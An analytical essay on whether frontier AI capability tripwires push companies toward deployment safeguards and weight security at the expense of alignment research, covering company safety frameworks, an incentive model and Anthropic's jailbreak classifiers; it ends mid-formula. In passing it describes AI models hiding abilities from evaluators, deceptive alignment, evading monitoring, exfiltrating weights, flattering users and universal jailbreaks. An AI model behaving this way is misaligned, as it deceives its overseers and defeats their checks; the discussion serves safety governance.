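# Do Capability Tripwires Reward Deployment Safeguards over Alignment Research?

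## Tripwire rules and the kinds of safety work

A capability tripwire is a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must either have extra protections in place or hold the model back. Below that level, development goes on as before. A tripwire regime is a set of voluntary or legal rules that works this way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set tripwires, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

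Much of the protection in these policies comes from filters that keep users from getting dangerous help and from security against theft of the model. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system that is more capable than its overseers reliably do what they intend, and these measures do little about that separate problem. Research on it is part of AI alignment. Critics argue that tripwires give companies little reason to fund this research, but the people who designed the first tripwires expected them to encourage it.

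### An if-then commitment, worked through

A tripwire regime is built from if-then commitments, which have the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place". The "if" is a capability threshold, also called a tripwire. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained if-then commitments in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

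Karnofsky's worked example is a large language model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to use one. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove the shortage of expertise. Karnofsky imagines a malicious user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep knowledge of the subject. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

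The most direct way to test whether a model could help ordinary people build a weapon would be to give them the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release one, and compare them with a group who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes tests that a developer can run. Volunteers can attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. A human expert can play the part of the AI over a chat channel, which shows researchers where advice helps most. The simplest test is to ask the model questions about biology. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good coach, but a high score shows little, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

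Researchers have since run the laboratory version. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded that the estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

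The laboratory result is also out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' transcripts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

All this makes it harder to tell whether the "if" condition has been met than one would expect from the formula. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Long laboratory studies do not help much, since more powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic says it has put the protections in place as a precaution in such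 cases.

Karnofsky's example attaches two protections to the threshold. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Each protection addresses a risk that the other leaves open. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get around this training. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model would be dangerous if stolen.

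If the developer cannot provide these protections, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky notes that this probably means pausing development as soon as tests warn that the threshold is near. Anthropic (2023) set out the steps in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the earliest company policy of this type. Staff would test a model regularly during training, with the alarm set somewhat below the level of real concern. If it went off before the protections against theft were ready, training would stop while staff checked for a false alarm. If the danger was real, training would stay stopped until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights immediately, and the chief executive would help decide whether to delete them.

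### Where the idea came from

The practice is a year older than Karnofsky's paper. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals in the announcement with originating the approach. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case for such policies.

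That case was partly diplomatic. Some people thought AI might soon be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it too early to worry. Both groups could agree to a promise that took effect only if tests found dangerous capabilities. From the beginning, METR also expected the policies to help developers decide which protective measures to prioritise, and its examples were information security, refusing harmful requests and alignment research.

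METR's examples, though, tend to put safeguards and security before alignment. For bioweapons, it asked for restrictions on use and for security. For a model able to copy itself and survive on the open internet, it asked for very good security, with assurance of alignment only "in the longer run". Alignment matters most for the most dangerous capabilities METR considered. If an AI system could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring such a system sooner, adequate protection might need "major advances in the basic science of AI safety", and a developer might have to commit to pausing indefinitely until those advances came.

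By late 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, then proposed six tripwires and gave three examples of protections difficult enough to be worth committing to in advance. Two were those from the bioweapons example, reliable safeguards on use and strong security for the weights. The third was assurance against "rogue" AI, meaning a sound plan for avoiding, detecting or countering a model that seeks power against its makers' intentions. Karnofsky called the science of doing this "young" and wrote that it was unclear how or when anyone could do it reliably. Lawmakers also took up the general approach. GovAI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to such company frameworks.

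The main alternative to a tripwire regime is a default prohibition, under which development stops until someone shows that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures, calls for a ban on building AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Under a tripwire regime, by contrast, development can continue when nobody knows whether it is safe, provided the tests have been run and found nothing.

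### Five kinds of safety work

The word "safety" covers at least five kinds of work at an AI company, and a rule can require some of them without requiring the rest.

Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Anthropic (2026) described four layers in plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy's update page. Access controls fit the restrictions to the customer. Classifiers, which are separate models, read conversations and block dangerous content in real time. Slower monitoring rechecks the output afterwards, and a response team patches new jailbreaks. Companies can also block users. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

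Weight security protects the model itself from theft. The same Anthropic plans would replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access, and employees would have to give a reason and get approval. The company also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders. Most of this is ordinary computer security done to a very high standard, and the people who do it don't need to know much about how a language model works.

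Capability evaluation tests what a model can do and therefore whether it has crossed a threshold. The novice trial is a slow and expensive example. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a quicker one by SecureBio, which got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio found no distinct step up in biological capabilities over earlier models.

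Applied alignment work means training, testing and auditing current models so that they behave as intended. It deals with models that do things their developer never wanted, whoever is using them, while deployment safeguards deal with users who want to do harm. One of the goals Anthropic published in 2026 is to set up systematic measures to ensure that Claude follows its "constitution", the company's description of how the model should behave. As part of its auditing work, the company published a report in February 2026 on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

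Fundamental alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems more capable than their overseers reliably do what is intended, and how anyone could know that they will. The problem of knowing separates it from applied work. Auditors can catch a current model's bad behaviour because they can usually recognise it. They may not recognise bad behaviour in a much more capable system, and its good behaviour under test is weaker evidence because it may know that it is being tested. Anthropic raised a version of this problem in 2023, when it warned that a misaligned model two levels up its scale might conceal its abilities from evaluators.

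Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is one example. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that its future standards might require developers to show from a model's internal mechanisms that it was unlikely to engage in certain catastrophic behaviours, and it listed this among "unsolved research problems". This would be part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Anthropic called its version an "affirmative case". The next step up for its models at the time was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In an early sketch of the level above that, Anthropic asked for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to argue that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe of its own accord.

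These categories overlap. Suppose a researcher builds a tool that shows which internal patterns accompany a false answer. An auditor can use it to clear next month's model for release, and a colleague can use it to study whether such evidence would still be informative in a system far more capable than its auditors. An outsider counting papers or job titles could put the tool in either category. Anthropic's hiring shows the same overlap. In 2023, the company reported that its interpretability team, along with its security, trust and safety, and red-teaming teams, had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

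Training methods can also count as both alignment research and deployment safeguards. Anthropic's first RSP lists Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using a set of written principles, both as a technique for alignment with human values and as a way to make models refuse harmful requests. Evaluation can lead to safeguard work. SecureBio noticed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer classifiers switched off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Weight security also has some bearing on alignment because, as METR pointed out, the model itself could one day try to get its weights out.

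Still, once the current model passes its tests, the applied alignment team's job is done until the next release. The fundamental alignment question remains unanswered, because it concerns future systems that people may be unable to check.

This difference matters because companies wanted tripwires to change what their staff worked on. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, it said it had hoped for an "internal forcing function", a public target that makes a company prioritise work it would otherwise neglect. Before releasing a model, a company must meet the conditions for the threshold the model has reached, so it has a commercial reason to fund whatever meets them. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its scheme "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues". In the bioweapons example, those issues are deployment safeguards, weight security and evaluating whether the model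 has reached the threshold. A developer could deal with all of them without learning anything about how to align a system more capable than its own staff. Which of the five kinds of work, then, does a tripwire regime give companies a reason to fund?

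## The incentive argument and what the rules require

Critics of tripwire regimes expect companies to fund deployment safeguards, weight security and capability evaluation, and to do less fundamental alignment research than they would have done without the rule. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Passing the condition is worth a great deal to the company, because until it passes it cannot sell its best model or, in some cases, go on developing it.
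2. The condition names work that staff can finish and that somebody can check.
3. Only a limited number of people at the company can do safety work.
4. So the company moves people to the work that the condition names, and away from alignment research that would not help it pass.

Premise 1 is false if the company can release the model anyway. It might judge its own compliance generously, put a low-effort stopgap in place, or rewrite the rule.

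Premise 2 is false if the condition requires evidence that only alignment research could supply, because passing would then reward alignment research. It is also false if the condition is so vague that nobody could tell whether the company had met it, because the company would then have little reason to do more than the minimum of any safety work.

Premise 3 is false if the company can hire as many people as it needs, or if the people who do the safeguards work would never have done alignment research. A security engineer who controls access to the weights, for example, would not otherwise be doing interpretability research. But training a classifier takes much the same skills as training a model to behave well, so the premise is more plausible for classifiers than for security.

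Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion can fail. Managers can protect the alignment team's budget, or the work named in the condition may also help alignment research, as interpretability tools built for an audit might.

Premise 2 is a claim about documents, so it is the easiest to test.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for the automation of AI research. A model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. Anthropic then had to meet both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard.

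The deployment standard required staff to work out how somebody could misuse the model and to build several layers of defence against that misuse. They had to show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. They also had to fix new jailbreaks quickly, decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working, set rules for trusted customers who get a less restricted model, and extend the safeguards to copies running on partners' computers. The security standard was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing the model's weights. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on this security.

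A manager can staff and schedule all of this work. Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and nobody could honestly say that about aligning a system more capable than its overseers. So premise 2 looks right for the weapons threshold.

The argument needs two qualifications. First, safeguards work never finishes, because users keep finding jailbreaks and Anthropic committed to reviewing and re-approving its safeguards at least once a year. Any pull on staff would therefore last well beyond the first release. Second, Anthropic set no number of red-teaming hours and no pass mark for checking its safeguards, reasoning that these depended on how well it could monitor use and respond to jailbreaks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard,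 and then shared the decision with the board.

Under the policy, once Anthropic had met the ASL-3 security standard, it could keep training more capable models whether or not it had met the deployment standard. Its right to continue development, probably the most valuable thing at stake, therefore depended on security, the kind of safety work least related to alignment.

Both ASL-3 standards deal with people who misuse or steal a model. The policy's background section gave the risk that a model "attempts to subvert the goals of its operators" as an example of a future risk that might call for changes. Only the AI research thresholds triggered a requirement that addressed misalignment. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable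 levels. Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence such a case would contain, including evidence on alignment, but did not say how much would be enough.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out a month before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too.

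OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Capabilities that fail any of the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm go on a separate list for research. Four of the five entries on that list concern what a model might do on its own: act for long periods without direction, hide its abilities during tests, copy itself and survive, or undermine the safeguards placed on it. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, describes the tracked risks as having "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

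So OpenAI used something close to premise 2 as a rule for choosing which risks to track. This was reasonable because a threshold is of little use if nobody can test for it. But the risks closest to the unsolved alignment problem ended up outside the part of the framework that can delay a release by itself.

The tracked part requires safeguards against misalignment in one case, before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. A model with High capability in AI self-improvement needs only security controls, which is odd, because a model that speeds up AI research could bring forward systems that nobody knows how to align. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but still "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". The review also noted that cyber is the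 only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is true of the tracked risks, but OpenAI's research categories include a wider "potential response", tied to the ability to act for long periods without direction, which is a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High capability in any tracked area.

The framework also leaves OpenAI a wide choice of safeguards. For each way in which a misaligned model could cause severe harm, the company can rely on one or more of five claims:

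- the model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it applies human values consistently, even in new situations;
- it follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule the harm out;
- people and other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it;
- it has no access to the tools or connections it would need.

Only the claims about values and instructions depend on how well the developer has aligned the model. A capability test can support the claim that the model is unable to do the harm, and ordinary engineering can support the claims about monitoring and restricted access. A developer with a release date will probably choose whichever claim it can support soonest. That may be sensible for the model in question, since a well-built sandbox does protect against a model too weak to escape it, but it does not help anyone align a model that could escape.

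At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, management makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can accept or reject, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

OpenAI has not published a version 3 of the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it promised to extend the framework and said it already required stronger evidence of alignment during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reports that in late September OpenAI was still working on rules to codify the practice.

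OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets out three tiers for loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the lowest tier falls short of human experts and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to. A model in the middle tier can do an expert's complex work and can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of test. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. It assigns no particular protection to any of them, and promises in general terms to reduce each risk to an acceptable level.

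### Google DeepMind's levels and the European code

Google DeepMind had levels for misalignment before that. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, covered deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it understands that doing so serves some other goal. The entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises the company's approach to this risk as detection and monitoring.

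The company set two levels, based on what it called instrumental reasoning. At the lower level, a model understands its situation and can act stealthily to such a degree that, without extra protection, the company could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company proposed automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning as protection. At the higher level, the company could not rule this out even with monitoring. It named no protection for that level and said research was under way.

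These two levels fit premise 2 closely. For the lower level, the company named monitoring, which engineers can build and test. At the higher level, where monitoring no longer works, only progress in alignment or some new kind of oversight would help, and the company named no safeguard. Leaving this open was honest, and in principle it could have created a strong incentive to make that progress if the company had also promised to stop when a model reached the higher level. Without such a promise, it doesn't reward any particular kind of work.

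In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, and set Critical Capability Levels, the company's name for its thresholds, for each. The current version, 3.1, is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the update, reports that the company merged misalignment and machine-learning research into a single domain and added Tracked Capability Levels to some domains. The merger makes some sense because a misaligned model would be especially dangerous if it were also doing the company's AI research, but it leaves misalignment without a domain of its own. The analysis finds the new version better overall but still reliant on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

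Google DeepMind's thresholds are less abrupt than the incentive argument assumes. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development. If so, some of this work would happen without the tripwire, and the tripwire accounts for less of the demand for staff.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that follow the chapter must assess four risks for every such model: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must therefore assess loss of control however the model scores on capability tests. But each company defines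 its own risk tiers, chooses its own protections and makes its own case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Rule | Threshold | Required protection | How it is checked | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic training; automation of an entry-level researcher's work; a higher level of each | ASL-3 deployment and security standards for weapons; ASL-3 security for AI research; ASL-4 standards still to be written | Written reports; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide and inform the board | An affirmative case on misaligned goals, at the AI research thresholds only |
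| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Security controls at High for all three; misuse safeguards for weapons and cyber; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has written the standard | Written reports; an internal group advises and company leaders decide; the board can reverse them | Safeguards against misalignment at High cyber capability, for large-scale internal use; a choice of five claims |
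| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for AI research combined with misalignment; Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | Safety and security measures matched to each level | Early-warning tests and a risk assessment; the company decides | Covered together with AI research since April 2026; earlier versions relied on monitoring |
| EU Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk; risk tiers that each company defines | Safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable | A report to the EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | One of four risks that companies must assess for every covered model |

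California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it lets them choose the thresholds and protections. Nationally, companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

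Premise 2 is well supported for misuse and theft, where the companies describe in some detail what they must build. It is less well supported for misalignment, where a company must make an argument, choose from a list of options, or assess the risk using its own judgment. A company could respond with serious alignment research or do very little. None of these rules makes a release depend on progress towards aligning systems more capable than the staff who check them, because their misalignment requirements concern the model being assessed.

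The order in which models reach the thresholds therefore matters a good deal. If models become dangerous in biology before they can automate AI research, a company spends the early years of the regime working on the conditions that deal most with safeguards and least with alignment.

### Rewarding one task out of two

A standard economic model of this problem comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has reason to drill the skills the test covers and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which tests don't measure.

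In a simple version, a worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured task, t₂. This effort has a personal cost, C(t₁, t₂), which includes tiredness, lost time and anything else the worker minds. The employer sees only a noisy measure of t₁ and pays a bonus of α per unit of that measure. The worker adds measured effort until the personal cost of one more unit equals α. The unmeasured task earns no bonus, so the worker does only as much of it as he or she likes doing for its own sake.

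What happens to the unmeasured task when the employer raises the bonus? The model gives

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder an extra unit of the unmeasured task becomes when the worker does an extra unit of the measured one. The denominator is positive under the usual assumption that work gets steadily harder as the worker does more, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether a bigger bonus increases or reduces the unmeasured work. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and a bigger bonus reduces the unmeasured work. If they draw on separate resources, C₁₂ is zero and the unmeasured work does not change. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus increases both.

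Premise 3 of the incentive argument amounts to the claim that C₁₂ is positive. C₁₂ is probably close to zero for weight security, positive for classifiers, and possibly negative for interpretability.

The model also has advice for the employer. Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth B₁ to the employer and an extra unit of unmeasured work is worth B₂. If the worker does not mind risk, the best bonus is

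α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

When the tasks compete, the bonus should fall as the unmeasured task becomes more important. Holmström and Milgrom found that in an extreme case, where the employer needs both tasks and the worker doesn't mind which one an hour goes to, the employer should pay a flat wage with no bonus. For tripwires, this would mean a weaker reward for passing. Few people would want that where the danger is a biological weapon, because B₁ is then very large too. The alternative is to find some measure of the neglected task, even a rough one, and reward that as well.

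In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer writes the contract and the worker responds to it. A company with a voluntary framework does both, so it can respond to a burdensome condition by changing it.

### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented to show how the argument works. A lab has 100 units of safety effort and values alignment research at 4 a unit. With no tripwire, it puts all its effort into alignment research and gets a total value of 400.

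Now the lab builds a model that crosses a threshold. Meeting the condition for release is worth 600 and takes 60 units of work on safeguards. That is 10 per unit, compared with 4 for alignment research, so the lab moves 60 units from alignment research to safeguards. Alignment research falls from 100 units to 40, and the lab's total rises to 760. The lab still values alignment research at 4 a unit, so it has cut that research without caring less about alignment.

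Suppose the lab instead hires people to supply the extra 60 units. Alignment research stays at 100 units, and the total is 1,000 before wages. Hiring is better than moving people if the new hires cost less than 4 a unit. But the lab would already have hired any alignment researchers available at that price, so the case is strongest when the new work needs people with different skills. For example, a security engineer who costs 3 a unit and knows nothing about alignment becomes worth hiring only after the tripwire.

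If the condition takes 300 units of effort, the lab doesn't have enough staff to meet it, and at 3 a unit it would give up 900 for a reward of 600. The lab would do better to get the rule changed. If that took 10 units, the lab would give up 40 in alignment research and gain 600. A very demanding condition can therefore take less effort away from alignment research than a moderate one, because the lab never tries to meet it.

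A condition about alignment might also be a weak incentive, even if somebody wrote one. Suppose, in the same example, that the lab could pass only by solving an alignment problem, and that 60 units of research had a one in ten chance of solving it. The expected reward would be 60, or 1 per unit, which would raise the return on alignment research from 4 to 5. Under the safeguards condition, the same reward came to 10 per unit because success was certain. The alignment condition is weaker mainly because the outcome of the research is uncertain, and rewording the condition would not change that.

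### Does the market already pay for alignment?

One early objection to RSPs was that they named no protection against a model that deceives its developers. Such a model could hide its abilities during testing, so the company might never learn that it had crossed a threshold. Even if the company found out, the usual protections would help little, because classifiers that screen customers' conversations and security measures that prevent theft of the weights are designed to stop people outside the company. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly supports the objection, since it required Anthropic to consider misaligned goals only at the AI research thresholds.

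Defenders of RSPs reply that reliable models sell, and that customers will not keep paying for an assistant that ignores instructions, makes up sources or deletes the wrong files. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how much this could matter. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human ratings, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI makes the same connection, perhaps without intending to, when it lists following instructions, working well with users and giving reliable answers among possible safeguards against a misaligned model. Any product manager would want these qualities for commercial reasons too.

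On this view, the market gives companies a reason to work on alignment, and the tripwire gives them a reason to build things that customers would never ask for. Hardly any customer gains from a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, and some lose when it blocks a harmless question by mistake. Anthropic promised that, among equally safe stopgap measures, it would choose whichever changed customers' experience least. Without a rule, a company would have little commercial reason to build such safeguards. So it may be sensible for a rule to reward them and not address alignment.

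I think the reply works for a good deal of applied alignment work and fails for most fundamental research.

Customers pay to avoid the failures they notice, and they sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of monitoring would sell as well as an honest one until something went wrong. Research on future systems earns nothing from today's customers.

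The illustration changes if the market pays for only part of alignment. Suppose the lab's 100 units consist of 50 units of applied work worth 6 each, because customers value the results, and 50 units of fundamental research worth 2 each. The average is still 4. When the tripwire requires 60 units, the lab takes them from where it loses least, which means all 50 units of fundamental research and then 10 of applied work. Alignment still has 40 units, as before, so the lab could truthfully report a sizeable alignment team even though none of those units is fundamental research.

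### What to look for at the companies

The argument and its rivals predict different things, and events at the companies can tell them apart.

If the critics are right, then as a model nears a threshold, researchers will move from alignment to safeguards or alignment projects will stall, while the total number of safety staff stays about the same. The timing of these changes is important evidence, because alignment teams also shrink for reasons unrelated to tripwires, such as resignations and changes of strategy.

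If companies can hire for the new work, safeguards and security teams will grow while alignment research holds steady or grows as well. In the illustration, alignment's share of safety effort falls from 100% to 40% when the lab moves people out of alignment research, and to about 63% when it hires instead and nobody leaves. Because the share falls in both cases, the evidence has to include absolute numbers.

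If a condition is more of a burden than it is worth, the company will revise it by raising the threshold, weakening the protection or changing who decides whether the company has complied. It will tend to do this shortly before a model would trip the old rule. The frameworks already leave room for such changes. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Companies are most likely to revise the conditions that nobody knows how to meet, including those about alignment.

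## Jailbreak classifiers and security under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This is the clearest case so far of a tripwire directing research. Anthropic published long accounts of what it built and how well it worked. Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time that January, later explained why the work got priority.

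### Protection without proof of danger

Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower weapons threshold when it activated the ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company reached that decision. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the protections, but it had improved at tasks related to biological weapons. After launching it, staff decided to prepare the protections for the next top model whether or not that model needed them. They wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start finding faults early. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons tests, and some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tried.

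The policy let Anthropic keep a model on the ordinary protections only if staff could show that it was well below the threshold. Otherwise, they had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic kept the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if later tests cleared Opus 4, but the question was still unresolved more than nine months later, when Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

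A tripwire can lead people to work on a task long before any model trips it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) presented the main ASL-3 safeguard in January 2025, four months before Opus 4 came out, and described the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments.

### What Anthropic took the standard to mean

The deployment standard called for measures that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote this requirement and also interpreted it, in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Under its interpretation, the company would identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals get and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to block unlikely routes as well or stop the likely ones every time, partly because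 such strictness could take effort away from its other work on reducing risk. The critics make a similar argument, but Anthropic used it to justify a less demanding safeguard.

After consulting weapons experts, Anthropic concluded that a beginner would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so one leaked answer would be of little use. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject and still produce detailed, correct answers. When Anthropic committed to the standard, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. It took the standard as a promise to change that.

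So a vague sentence in the policy became a fairly definite engineering target. The plan included the classifiers, slower monitoring and exemptions for trusted customers. It also called for outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and for a bounty programme that would pay between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

The ASL-3 measures also had a narrow target. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to keep people from getting single facts that anyone can look up. The threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the first classifiers dealt only with biological ones.

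Anthropic expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which suggests how much protection it thought sufficient. Someone working on a weapon for 90 days might then have a working jailbreak on 9 to 18 of them. Anthropic anticipated this objection, arguing that jailbreaks usually make the model's answers worse and that a weapons project needs steady advice. That is plausible for a beginner who keeps getting stuck in the laboratory. It is less reassuring if someone can get a good plan in one day and carry it out without the model, a possibility that Anthropic acknowledged but thought less likely.

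### How the classifiers work

The method starts with a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues call this list a constitution, though it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Their list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed content matters as much as the forbidden content, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry will tend to block all chemistry.

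A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions and answers in each category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises them in the ways attackers do, and another program generates new attacks. The researchers add a large amount of harmless text so that the filters also learn to recognize ordinary use.

With these examples they train two filters, both of them language models. The input filter reads what the user has typed. The output filter reads the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops there. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces the quantity

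L = λL₀ + Σₜ B(y, pₜ), with t running from 1 to T.

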